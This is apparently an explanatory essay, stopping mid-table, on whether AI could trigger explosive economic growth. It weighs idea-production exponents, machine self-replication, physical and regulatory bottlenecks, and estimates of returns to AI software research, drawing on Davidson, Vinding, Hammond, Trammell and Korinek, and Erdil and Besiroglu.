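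The result depends heavily on β. If β is 0.9, λk exceeds it by only 0.1, so growth would take about 467 years to reach 30 percent, and technology would have to improve by a factor of 577 billion along the way. An economy could easily run out of possible improvements before then, even though it meets the condition for acceleration. If β is 3, close to the estimate for the US economy, the loop is too weak and growth falls. Technology takes 75 years to double, by which time it is growing by only 0.5 percent a year.

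These times also assume that better technology leads to more research immediately. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a physical process that delays slowed greatly, but does not offer it as an argument by analogy. In the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because a small fraction of them emerged late. Without that delay, the same multiplication would have doubled it every tenth of a second. Delays in the economy, such as the time it takes to build laboratories and computers, could similarly slow an acceleration without preventing it.

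### A one-off jump in research effort

Suppose a breakthrough in AI multiplies research effort by 100 overnight, and effort then stays constant. Let λ be 0.5 and β be 3, with technology growing by 2 percent a year beforehand. The square root of 100 is 10, so growth jumps to 20 percent a year.

Growth doesn't stay at that rate. It halves once A³ has doubled, which takes only a 26 percent improvement in technology and happens in under two years. After 15 years growth is back at 2 percent, and technology is about 2.15 times as advanced as when the breakthrough came, compared with about 1.35 times under steady 2 percent growth. The breakthrough has therefore made technology about 60 percent more advanced than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain, but growth is no faster than before.

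Innovation per researcher falls to a tenth of its old level on the day of the jump and to a hundredth after 15 years. Innovation per human, with a fixed population, rises tenfold and then returns to its old level. To hold growth at 20 percent, research effort would have had to more than triple every year after the jump.

The values in this example are less favourable to growth than the ratio Erdil and Besiroglu take from the US data. With λ still at 0.5, that ratio would put β at about 1.6. The jump would then take 28 years to wear off and leave technology about 4.2 times as advanced. But for any β above zero, a single increase in effort, however large, can't raise the growth rate permanently.

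### Exponential effort and linear progress

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that scientific progress has been roughly linear even though the resources put into research have grown exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he thought physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, and possibly a little less. He also wrote that computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while knowledge of algorithms was only a few times broader. His judgments of progress are impressions of how much discoveries mattered, and he offered no measurements to support them.

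To explain the pattern, Chollet simulated a field of science with 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random impact and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100 points. Researchers arrived one after another, each with 100 points of effort to spend, and chose the remaining discoveries that would give the greatest total impact. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially, so progress stays linear only if resources grow exponentially.

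His figures for these three researchers don't support that conclusion very well. In an exponential decline, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of what the previous one did, but the second achieved 39 percent as much as the first, and the third 79 percent as much as the second. The figures are much closer to a rule in which total impact rises with the square root of total effort. By that rule, two researchers together would achieve 1.41 times as much as the first alone, and three would achieve 1.73 times as much. In the simulation, they achieved 1.39 and 1.69 times as much.

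The square-root rule is the idea-production equation with λ = 1 and β = 2. If effort grows exponentially under that rule, total impact also grows exponentially, at half the rate. Progress in the simulation must eventually fall below the rule because the field contains only 100 discoveries. Chollet acknowledged that an unlimited supply of discoveries would change the result. He also considered that new fields open up, as computer science did, but assumed that they become harder to find in the same way.

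For exponential effort to bring only linear progress in A, each further step must take more effort than the last by the same factor. No fixed β can produce this, so β would have to keep rising as technology advanced, and growth would slow even with an exponentially growing research staff. But Chollet was describing progress in understanding, which need not translate one for one into what an economy can produce. If each step in understanding raises productivity by a certain percentage, as Webb argued discoveries usually do, linear progress in understanding means exponential growth in A. Chollet's observation is then the ordinary case of steady growth from an exponentially growing staff, which fits any fixed β above zero.

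Chollet also modelled an AI that uses its discoveries to improve itself. Each discovery makes it faster, but later discoveries add less and less, so its total gain in ability approaches a ceiling. Near the ceiling, it hardly gets any faster while its discoveries keep losing value, so progress dwindles. This outcome follows from the assumption that the gains have a ceiling. Chollet allowed that the AI's progress might be exponential for a while if enough big discoveries were available at the start. He also allowed that exponentially growing computing resources could keep its progress linear, or make it faster than linear if they grew fast enough. He therefore accepts a version of the acceleration condition, and the remaining question is how fast the resources can grow.

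His historical examples can't settle this because they come from the century after 1890, when, on Davidson's account, the ideas feedback loop had already broken. The number of scientists grew exponentially, but scientific progress was not speeding up that growth.

A more pessimistic version of the argument would rule out an explosion even if resources grew very fast. Yudkowsky calls it "intelligence fizzle" and describes it as one of several positions on self-improving AI. On this view, most interesting problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for a linear gain in performance. An AI that put 1,000 units of work into improving itself might then get a return equal to the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. Reinvesting those 6.9 units would raise the return by less than 0.01. A million copies of a brilliant mathematician would likewise accomplish only a little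 more than one copy.

A logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any positive power, so this position implies that λ falls towards zero as research effort becomes very large. The US data can't rule that out, since they cover only a 23-fold increase in effort. They aren't evidence for it either, because a falling λ and a high β would both make innovation per researcher fall.

### When difficulty cancels a larger population

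Vinding objects that innovation per person may fall so much that even a far larger population of innovators would not cause an explosion. If the population grows once and then stops, he is right for any β above zero, although growth might be very fast for some years. If better technology keeps increasing the number of innovators, he is right only if β/λ is greater than k.

With k = 1 and no crowding, this means a β above 1. The estimate for computer chips, roughly 0.2, is far below that, while the estimate for the whole US economy, about 3, is well above it. The economy-wide figure is more relevant to a forecast of world output, so Vinding's position is strong as long as k stays near 1. It becomes much weaker if AI lets people turn output into researchers and workers as easily as they now turn it into machines, because k could then be 3 or more.

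Davidson accepts that nobody would predict an explosion by extrapolating the returns to research over the past century. In effect, he claims that research on AI will eventually yield much higher returns than the average research of that period, because AI would restore the ideas feedback loop. A critic who accepts everything Bloom and colleagues found about falling innovation per researcher would still have to argue separately that this loop would be too weak to cause an explosion.

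Vinding based his 12 percent ceiling on growth in a robot economy on falling innovation per head, but output per head can rise even while innovation per head falls. Suppose the number of robots grows by 12 percent a year and robots do all the research and all other work, with λ = 1 and β = 3. Technology growth then settles at 4 percent a year, even though innovation per robot falls by about 11 percent a year. If output rises in proportion to both the number of robots and the technology level, it grows by about 16 percent a year. The 12 percent ceiling holds only if output per robot does not rise over time, which is a much stronger assumption than falling innovation per robot.

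Growth of 16 percent is only about half of what an explosion requires, so Vinding's broader conclusion holds if the number of robots keeps growing at 12 percent. On the same assumptions, the number of robots would have to grow by 22 or 23 percent a year for output to grow by 30 percent.

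## Growth from building more machines with the same technology

In the last example, robots do all the work, their number grows by 12 percent a year, and they also improve. Most of the growth comes from their rising number. Such an economy could in principle grow without any new ideas, and its growth rate would depend on how quickly machines can make more machines.

### Diminishing returns, with and without workers

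Economists often write output as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and α, the capital share, is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. In rich economies α is about 0.35. Doubling the number of machines while the workforce stays the same then raises output by only 27 percent. But twice as many machines also wear out each year, so replacements take a growing share of output. Eventually they absorb everything people save, and growth stops.

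If machines can do the workers' jobs, investment adds to the workforce as well as to its equipment, and doubling both doubles output. In the limiting case, labour drops out of the equation:

Y = A × K

K now counts machines of every kind, including those that replace workers, and A no longer means total factor productivity (TFP). Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret it as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, then

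growth rate = s × A − d

Let A be 1, the saving rate 50 percent and depreciation 10 percent. A hundred machines produce enough in a year to build another hundred. People consume half of that output and invest the other half, which adds 50 machines, while 10 old ones wear out. The economy ends the year with 140 machines, 40 percent more than it started with. The growth rate stays constant because A, the saving rate and depreciation don't change, and after ten years the economy is about 29 times as large. Innovation per human and innovation per researcher are both zero throughout.

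This growth can start only after one enormous innovation, the invention of machines that can do all the work. Trammell and Korinek add that the machines need not be cheap at first. If they can be built at all, however expensive they are, and wages keep rising, employers will eventually find them worth buying.

Total growth would rise gradually. Suppose such machines start out producing 1 percent of the world's output, their expansion is funded only from what they produce, and their output grows by 40 percent a year while the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent. Total growth would be just under 10 percent after ten years and pass 30 percent after about 18.

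The number of machines can also grow much faster than consumption. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build more machines without human workers, but making consumer goods still requires them. If α is 0.35 in the consumer goods sector, a 40 percent rise in machines raises consumption by only about 12 percent.

The formula also fits today's economy if K includes people's skills. The economist Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) estimated that in 1995 about 56 percent of the world's capital was making more capital, at a rate of 15 percent a year, and that 5 percent of all capital wore out each year. Those figures give growth of 3.4 percent a year. Hanson acknowledged that one assumption behind the estimate was somewhat arbitrary. If the share making more capital and the rate of wear stayed the same, growth of 30 percent a year would require capital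 to reproduce at 62.5 percent a year, about four times as fast.

### How cheap a machine worker has to be

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how fast an economy could grow with no technical progress once people can build AI workers as well as ordinary capital. The answer depends on c, the cost of the computing hardware and electricity for an AI system that does one person's work. Using US data, they find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

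c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They put c at about $15,000, assuming the hardware prices of the time and AI software as efficient as the human brain. A 20 percent saving rate, normal for a Western country, would then be just enough.

This calculation ignores depreciation. The following table uses their model but subtracts 10 percent a year for it.

| Cost of one machine worker | A | Growth if people save 20 percent | Growth if people save 50 percent |
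|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 20 percent | 65 percent |
| $27,000 | 1.0 | 10 percent | 40 percent |
| $100,000 | 0.4 | below zero | 10 percent |
| $150,000 | 0.3 | below zero | 5 percent |

Where growth is below zero, the machines don't produce enough to replace themselves, and an economy would go on depending on people.

The results are very sensitive to cost. The $15,000 figure doesn't include a body, and an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost around $100,000 in the mid-2010s. Office work wouldn't need a body, and robots would probably get cheaper as factories made more of them. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computation as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, which they consider possible, software workers alone would cost $150,000 each. They expect falling hardware prices to solve this within 10 to 20 years. They may well be right, but cheaper hardware is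 innovation, so the explosion would no longer come only from building more machines.

Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect. If new investment takes around two years to become working machines, an economy that would otherwise grow by 50 percent a year before depreciation would still grow by about 31 percent.

### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

A few years after his 1998 essay, Hanson modelled an economy in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* in which computers start out as tools and later become cheap enough to replace workers. To keep his estimates conservative, he assumed that doubling all inputs would less than double output. In the model, a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by 0.25 percent, the same increase in ordinary capital raises it by 0.5 percent, and the same increase in computers raises it by 0.02 percent. Computer prices halve every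 two years, general technology improves by 1 percent a year and the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year.

Before machines replace workers, this economy grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months, because labour's 0.25 now belongs to computers. Their price halves every two years, so the number that a fixed budget buys grows at a continuous rate of ln 2 / 2, or about 34.7 percent a year. This adds 0.27 × 34.7, or 9.4 percentage points, to annual output growth, and general technology adds another 1 point. Reinvesting the extra output multiplies the total by 1/(1 − 0.77), or about 4.3, which gives 45 percent.

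Some jobs may stay human, for example because customers like being served by a person. If labour therefore keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months and growth is still slightly above 30 percent.

The explosion in this model depends heavily on falling computer prices, although people sometimes cite the model to show that replacing workers is enough. With constant computer prices, the formula gives growth of only about 4.3 percent after machines replace workers, the same as before. If general technology also stood still, growth would fade to zero, because the exponents on everything people can accumulate add up to 0.77, compared with exactly 1 in the Y = A × K economy.

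### Adding ideas

Machine-building and the ideas feedback loop reinforce each other, and together they can produce an explosion that neither would produce alone. Let A mean TFP again and keep the number of human workers fixed, so that output is proportional to A × K^α. If people invest a constant share of output, capital stays roughly in proportion to output. Putting Y in place of K gives

Y ∝ A × Y^α, and therefore Y ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

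A 1 percent improvement in technology thus raises output by 1/(1−α) percent, because the extra output pays for extra machines. If research receives a fixed share of output, the effort response k is also 1/(1−α). Growth accelerates when λk is greater than β, where λ is the crowding exponent and β the difficulty exponent, so the condition is

λ/(1−α) > β, or equivalently α + λ/β > 1

(Capital lags behind output when growth is speeding up, but Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition without assuming that the two stay in proportion.)

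With α = 0.35, λ = 1 and β = 3, k is about 1.5, but an explosion requires k to be more than 3. Equivalently, the sum α + λ/β is 0.68 and would have to exceed 1. For these values of λ and β, the capital share α would have to exceed about 0.67. If Ekerdt and Wu are right about the falling ability of researchers, λ/β is about 0.6 and the sum is 0.95, so the capital share would only have to exceed 0.4.

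Replacing workers with machines raises α. Trammell and Korinek estimate that natural resources receive under 5 percent of income, which leaves α at about 0.95 if machines do everything else. That is far above the threshold on either estimate. Even at β = 3, machines would only have to take over about half of labour's current share of income. This could require automating much more than half of all jobs, though, because goods made by machines tend to become cheap. Farming, for instance, has become highly mechanised, and its share of income has shrunk.

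If α reaches 1, any steady improvement in technology makes growth accelerate, however hard ideas are to find, because the growth rate, s × A − d, rises whenever A does.

### The duplicator and the industrial explosion

Karnofsky, in *The Duplicator*, illustrated this combination with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people. In his example, 100 people produce 100 units of resources a year, making a copy takes 10 units, and the 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5 percent. If all the output went into copying, there would be 110 people in the second year, each producing 1.05 units. Output would grow by 15.5 percent, and 10 percentage points of that would come from copying at constant technology.

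Higher productivity also lets the economy make more copies, so growth speeds up. Even if productivity never rose by more than 5 percent a year, the economy would be doubling every year after about 45 years. Karnofsky thought a duplicator could make the world economy double every year or even every month until it reached its limits. The example leaves out the cost of keeping the copies alive and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. Its main use is to show how much of today's slow growth comes from the time it takes to raise and train a person.

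Some forecasters expect machines to play the duplicator's part in an "industrial explosion", which they divide into three stages:

- **AI directs human workers.** Better instructions might double what a manual worker produces, better management might triple what firms get out of their workers, and people who lose office jobs might double the manual workforce. Together this would raise physical output about tenfold, once.
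- **Robots build robots.** With today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it, the number of robots might double in about a year.
- **Very small machines take over.** Small things reproduce faster than large ones. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, which suggests how fast machines might eventually multiply.

The one-year figure rests partly on US manufacturing, which in 2022 added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that value were new factories and machines, manufacturing could duplicate its buildings and equipment in about two years, and AI managers might shorten this. But human workers produce part of the $2.6 trillion, so robots would first have to replace them, and mines and power stations would have to keep up. Even if doubling took two and a half years, the robot population would still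 grow by more than 30 percent a year.

Learning would then speed up growth. In related industries, production typically has to double between one and five times before costs halve. If costs halved every three doublings, and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take half a year each and the three after that a quarter of a year each. If nothing stopped it, the whole acceleration would take six years. Without learning, the number of robots would keep doubling every year.

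### How fast machine numbers grow

The number of robots is far from doubling every year. The stock that Vinding extrapolated consists mostly of industrial robots and grows by about 12 percent a year, so it takes around six years to double. As of 2025, manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total.

AI chips are multiplying much faster. According to Trammell and Korinek, the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months for six years, or roughly 130 percent growth a year. If AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain, the chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual workers. At the same growth rate, that number would reach 165 million, the size of the US labour force, in under three and a half years. These figures include better chips as well as more of them, so they overstate growth from building more machines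 alone. Chips also need electricity, and the world's supply grows by only a few percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu budget $30,000 for a chip and another $30,000 for its electricity over three years. Trammell and Korinek looked through the supply chains for robots and computers and found little sign so far of an explosion driven by machines.

Shah wouldn't project current growth rates forward. To explain why, he imagines an old technology that improves by 5 percent a year and whose use grows by 10 percent, and a newer one that improves by 20 percent a year but still works less well. When the newer one catches up, he expects growth in use to rise from 10 percent to more than 20, perhaps after a delay. He suggests that a forecaster in 1975 would have done better to ask when personal computers would beat other office equipment than to extrapolate their sales. He expects AI to overtake today's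 software in this way, and robots that run on general-purpose AI models to overtake conventional ones.

Vinding replies that machines have been overtaking people task by task for a long time. Tools have outperformed bare hands at harvesting for millennia, and computers have outperformed people at calculation for decades. Machines have taken over more of the work that drives growth, yet economic growth has nearly halved over the same decades. If robots pass people one task at a time, and firms buy them at a matching pace, familiar growth rates could continue. He adds that 12 percent a year is still fast, since after 20 years factories would make more robots in one year than had existed at the start.

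Trammell and Korinek review a model that shows why so much automation could leave growth unchanged. Production needs every task, so output depends on the tasks that only people can do. When machines take over some of these, people can concentrate on the rest. If tasks depend on each other to a plausible degree and machines are plentiful, automating 1 percent of the *remaining* human tasks each year raises output by about 2 percent a year indefinitely. That growth rate is similar to the past century's and to Vinding's forecast.

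But suppose machines take over 1 percent of the *original* tasks each year. Growth starts at 2 percent, reaches 4 percent when half the tasks remain and 20 percent when a tenth remain. For decades, this history would be hard to tell apart from the steady one, so the lack of acceleration so far is weak evidence for either side. Which side is right depends on how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the earlier ones. Hanson considered a case where people's advantage over computers is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from a quarter of jobs to three quarters in four years. At ordinary growth of 2.5 percent, this shift would take about six years. If people's advantage in the hardest jobs is a thousandfold, the shift would take much longer, and Vinding's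 gradual picture would be closer to the truth.

### Land, minerals and permits

People can't build more land, and they can increase some other inputs only slowly. How much this limits growth depends on how easily machines can substitute for those inputs. Suppose α is 0.95 and a fixed input such as land accounts for the other 0.05. In the example with 50 percent saving and 10 percent depreciation, growth in the number of machines then takes 15 years to fall from 40 percent to 30, by which time there are almost 90 times as many machines. If technology also improves by 1.5 percent a year, growth in output eventually settles at 1.5/0.05, or 30 percent.

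A stricter limit applies if output needs the fixed input in constant proportion. Erdil and Besiroglu note that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output could grow only as fast as the built-up area, it could increase 67-fold, which would take 16 years at 30 percent a year. Sunlight would allow a larger increase in energy use. Trammell and Korinek point out that rare-earth metals are common in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so people could extract far more with enough energy.

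The small share of income that goes to natural resources may understate how much they could limit growth. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that energy and other resources are hard to replace in the short run but much easier to replace over longer periods. An explosion would leave little time to find substitutes, so a shortage that a market could overcome in 20 years might stop an economy that doubles every two years.

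Erdil and Besiroglu also roughly estimate the chance that growth will hit another bottleneck before it speeds up tenfold. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the beginning of agriculture, and they count one new bottleneck over that period, the limit on how fast human populations can grow. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40 percent chance of another. They think the true chance is lower, between 10 and 33 percent. The rule's result is weak evidence because it rests on a single past event.

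Permits may limit growth sooner than minerals do. In his 1998 essay, Hanson listed regulatory approval, legal judgments and places to put waste among the inputs that can hold back growth when everything else gets cheaper. Even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, he argued, the economy would gain little at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. A technology would have to improve almost every kind of investment to raise growth dramatically, and he doubted that any single technology could do this quickly. Machines that can do any job come closer to this than electricity or computers did, but building more of them and the factories they work in would still require permits.

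Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the gains would be too large for governments to resist. From the 1780s, Britain tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving, but smugglers defeated the policy within decades. The comparison is weaker for permits, since a power station is much harder to hide than a blueprint. But one large country with permissive rules might be enough to start a growth explosion.

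### Hammond's objections

Samuel Hammond, who wrote the Foundation for American Innovation essay on the limits to explosive growth, thinks models of this kind assume their conclusion. He points out that Y = A × K needs an α of exactly 1. Growth from accumulation eventually fades if α is slightly lower, and output accelerates toward infinity if it is slightly higher. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects machine-building alone to sustain growth forever, but it is less damaging to forecasts of an explosion. With α at 0.95, growth can stay above 30 percent for many years before it fades, and if the model also includes new ideas, α only has to pass the threshold.

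That threshold depends on λ/β, which Hammond expects to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. At an α of 0.95, the ratio would have to fall from about 0.32 to below 0.05 before the acceleration condition failed. He also doubts that growth in single industries adds up to growth in the whole economy. A pizzeria may get better at making pizza as it expands, but people eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't help much with those. This is a reason not to assume large spillovers from each new idea, but it doesn't affect the basic case for Y = A × K, which only requires that doubling the number of pizzerias, hamburger restaurants and staff can double the output of both foods.

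Hammond cites evidence that migrants from poor countries to the United States immediately close 40 percent or more of the wage gap with Americans. He concludes that rich countries owe their wealth more to technology and institutions than to accumulated inputs, which seems to count against growth from building more machines with the same technology. But a robot built in the United States would also work with American technology and institutions, so it might be about as productive as the migrant.

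His argument about consumption is harder to answer. People have to want all this output, and they have only 24 hours a day to enjoy it. If the owners of capital spent everything on more capital, he expects the result to be empty buildings and collapsing profits. In the 40 percent example, people consume half of output, so after ten years they would have to consume 29 times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that giving everyone the living standard of their country's richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude, with no new technology. That could keep demand growing for a decade or two if ordinary people received enough of the income. If a small group owned the machines, its members would have to find uses for vastly more than they consume now. Trammell and Korinek find that when technology keeps improving, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people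 become less and less willing to trade present consumption for future consumption as they get richer.

Finally, Hammond doubts that existing institutions could survive such growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China's growth of around 10 percent a year, with a peak near 15, as a precedent for rapid investment. Hammond objects that China started from a much lower base and was catching up. He expects AI to speed growth up, perhaps dramatically, before it settles down again, but he struggles to imagine 30 percent growth "on a sustained basis". Davidson's threshold has no minimum duration, so a surge of only a few years could fit Hammond's forecast and still count as an explosion.

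## Whether more AI research effort produces more innovation

Growth models in which AI closes the ideas feedback loop treat AI systems as extra researchers. In these models, more AI systems mean more research effort, and more effort means faster progress. But the extra effort could fail to speed up progress. AI researchers might duplicate one another's work, or have to wait for scarce computing power or for physical tests that take as long as before. People might also still have to do some of the tasks, which would hold up the rest.

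### How many AI researchers there could be

Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year. The estimate combines about 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power available for running AI models with a roughly tenfold annual fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability. If both trends lasted until AI systems did as much research as people, total research effort would be 13 times as large one year later.

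The tenfold figure rests partly on prices. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept smaller profits. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) tried to isolate the contribution of software. They concluded that software efficiency doubles about every six months, or quadruples in a year. At that rate, AI research effort would grow tenfold a year.

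Forethought expects AI to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Suppose technology normally improves by 1.5 percent a year, so that a century multiplies it by about 4.5, and let the crowding exponent λ be 1 and the difficulty exponent β be 3. By the end of the century, the same percentage gain takes about 90 times as much research effort as at the start. Fitting that century of progress into a decade would take ten times today's effort at the start and 900 times at the end. Even if effort grew only tenfold a year, it would pass 900 times today's level in about three years.

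So a shortage of AI researchers is unlikely to prevent an explosion once AI can do everything human researchers do. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility, though, that an early system would need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million such systems would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

### Whether extra effort has sped up progress before

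Evidence that more research makes technology improve faster is surprisingly hard to find in economic data. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) re-analysed the figures that Bloom and colleagues used for the US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by about 5.2 percent a year and total factor productivity by about 1.4 percent. Both rose so steadily that the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the effect of extra effort from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

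The analysis could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra effort had no effect on growth. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks growth in the number of researchers drove US productivity must have other reasons for thinking so. One such reason is that new technologies come out of research. But the US trend is very weak evidence of what a sudden hundredfold increase in effort would do.

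The evidence from computer chess is clearer. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change, so there are detailed records of both effort and progress. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests per day and progress by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well. They found a λ of about 0.39, and here the effect of effort was statistically significant. At that value, the immediate effect of a hundredfold increase in testing is to make progress only about six times faster. Developers may run more tests when improvements look achievable, which would distort the estimate.

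We would expect a λ this low if researchers often duplicate each other's work. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier estimates that also found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. AI researchers could duplicate even more work, because a million copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas. But they might also share results faster than people do.

### When nine tenths of a project becomes instant

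A research project might take ten months, with scientists spending nine months reading, planning, writing code and analysing results, and one month waiting for a physical test. If AI did the nine months of work instantly, the project would take one month, so it would be ten times as fast. Even an AI a million times more capable could not speed it up further unless it found a way to shorten the test or do without it.

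If a share p of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes 1/(1−p) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and a hundredfold speed-up requires automating 99 percent of the work.

For the same reason, speeding up one research activity does not necessarily speed up results by as much. Eth and Davidson had heard from several AI researchers that an early coding assistant roughly doubled their productivity while programming, though this was the researchers' impression and not a measurement. If programming took 30 percent of their time, their research as a whole would have become only about 18 percent faster.

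If a tenfold speed-up applied to the whole economy, growth would still rise from 3 percent a year to about 30, which is enough for a growth explosion. But the speed-up would fade, like the effect of any one-off jump in research effort.

Fields differ in how much of their work has to wait for physical tests. Forethought expects the greatest speed-ups where researchers can rely on reasoning and simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

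To represent physical work, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* splits research effort into cognitive labour C and physical inputs P:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The exponent 0.7 comes from US data in which about 70 percent of research spending pays for labour. If P stays the same, a 100-fold rise in C raises research effort 25-fold, and a million-fold rise raises it about 16,000-fold. In the earlier calculation, research effort had to rise 900-fold, which would now take about 17,000 times as much cognitive labour. If cognitive labour grows tenfold a year, reaching that level takes a little over four years.

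This equation has no ceiling, whereas the ten-month project can never become more than ten times as fast. The equation assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for a lack of physical work. Sometimes it can, as when better predictions let a chemist make fewer compounds or a good simulation replaces a wind tunnel. But if a drug trial has to follow patients for two years, more thinking can't shorten it. Spending shares measure how important thinking and equipment are at today's proportions, but they are a poor guide to what happens when one of them becomes a million times more plentiful.

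A fixed delay, such as three years of testing for every discovery, would only postpone an explosion. Delays do more to slow a feedback loop in which each round of research has to wait for the previous round's results.

### Vinding's two models

Vinding generalises the bottleneck argument from single projects to the whole economy. He distinguishes individual cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes both clever people and a huge collection of tools that nobody could replace just by thinking harder. His two models of progress, Model 1 and Model 2, differ in how much individual thinking contributes.

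In Model 1, where human thinking is by far the main bottleneck, machines overtake people in the abilities that matter within perhaps months or weeks. After that, only the machines' own abilities limit progress, and the economy starts doubling every few months or faster.

In Model 2, thinking is one bottleneck among many. People and machines form a network in which each generation of tools helps make the next. If every combustion engine had vanished in 1950, growth would have stopped until people rebuilt them, however clever the engineers were. In this model, machines overtake people over decades or even centuries. Growth continues roughly on trend even when AI surpasses people at every mental task, because the other bottlenecks remain.

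Vinding thinks history fits Model 2 better. People 20,000 years ago had brains at least as large as ours but made almost no technological progress, so he attributes most of the later change to tools and culture. He also argues that if human thinking were the main bottleneck, growth should have risen as computers took over more tasks, but it slowed.

He considers this weak evidence. As with the ten-month project, most of the speed-up comes only when very little human work is left, so slow growth during partial automation is compatible with either model.

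A defender of Model 1 can reply that computers have not yet mastered the right abilities, such as strategic planning or writing software. Vinding takes this seriously but asks why these abilities should matter so much more than calculation did. He thinks that existing hardware largely limits the production of computer hardware, and that better plans and code would provide only limited help.

He also gave reasons to expect AI progress itself to slow within a few years, including the cost of training larger models, limited memory bandwidth and a shortage of high-quality text. One measure of AI ability has kept rising quickly since then. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites figures in which this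 length has doubled every four to seven months. The tasks come from software and research, so the trend is weak evidence about factories or power stations.

Shah accepts most of Model 2 but still thinks growth could explode, because an explosion doesn't depend on AI removing one crucial bottleneck. If output can fund more AI systems, chips, power stations and laboratories, all of these can expand together, although a shortage of any one would hold back the rest.

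A long list of bottlenecks is therefore weaker evidence against an explosion than it might seem, because a bottleneck prevents one only if people and machines can neither expand it quickly nor find a substitute. Vinding reasonably answers that the more inputs growth depends on, the more likely at least one of them is to expand slowly. In the same discussion, another participant suggested that the slow input might be human instructions. If AI systems wait for people to ask for better batteries or a new program, growth might depend on how fast people can decide what they want.

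### When AI improves its own software

Physical bottlenecks should matter less in AI software than in any other field. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems took over all AI software research while the amount of computer hardware stayed fixed. They call a self-sustaining acceleration under these conditions a software intelligence explosion.

Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort response k is 1 and the general acceleration condition becomes λ > β. Researchers usually write this with the ratio

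r = λ/β

and progress feeds on itself if r is greater than 1. Roughly speaking, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an example in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The table compares a case where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last with one where it takes 1.5 times as many.

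| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (×3) | Months | Papers needed (×1.5) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. When the number of papers triples, r is about 0.63 and each doubling takes longer than the last. When the number rises by half, r is about 1.7 and the doublings speed up so much that efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Real software has limits, and r would have to fall as efficiency approached them.

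Progress can be fast for a while even when r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. If r is 3, the doublings take 30, 19, 12 days and so on, and the acceleration would be over within three months.

### Estimates of r

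Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. The table shows their estimates and the speed of progress in each field, with the US economy for comparison.

| Field | Efficiency gain per year | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55 percent | 0.8 |
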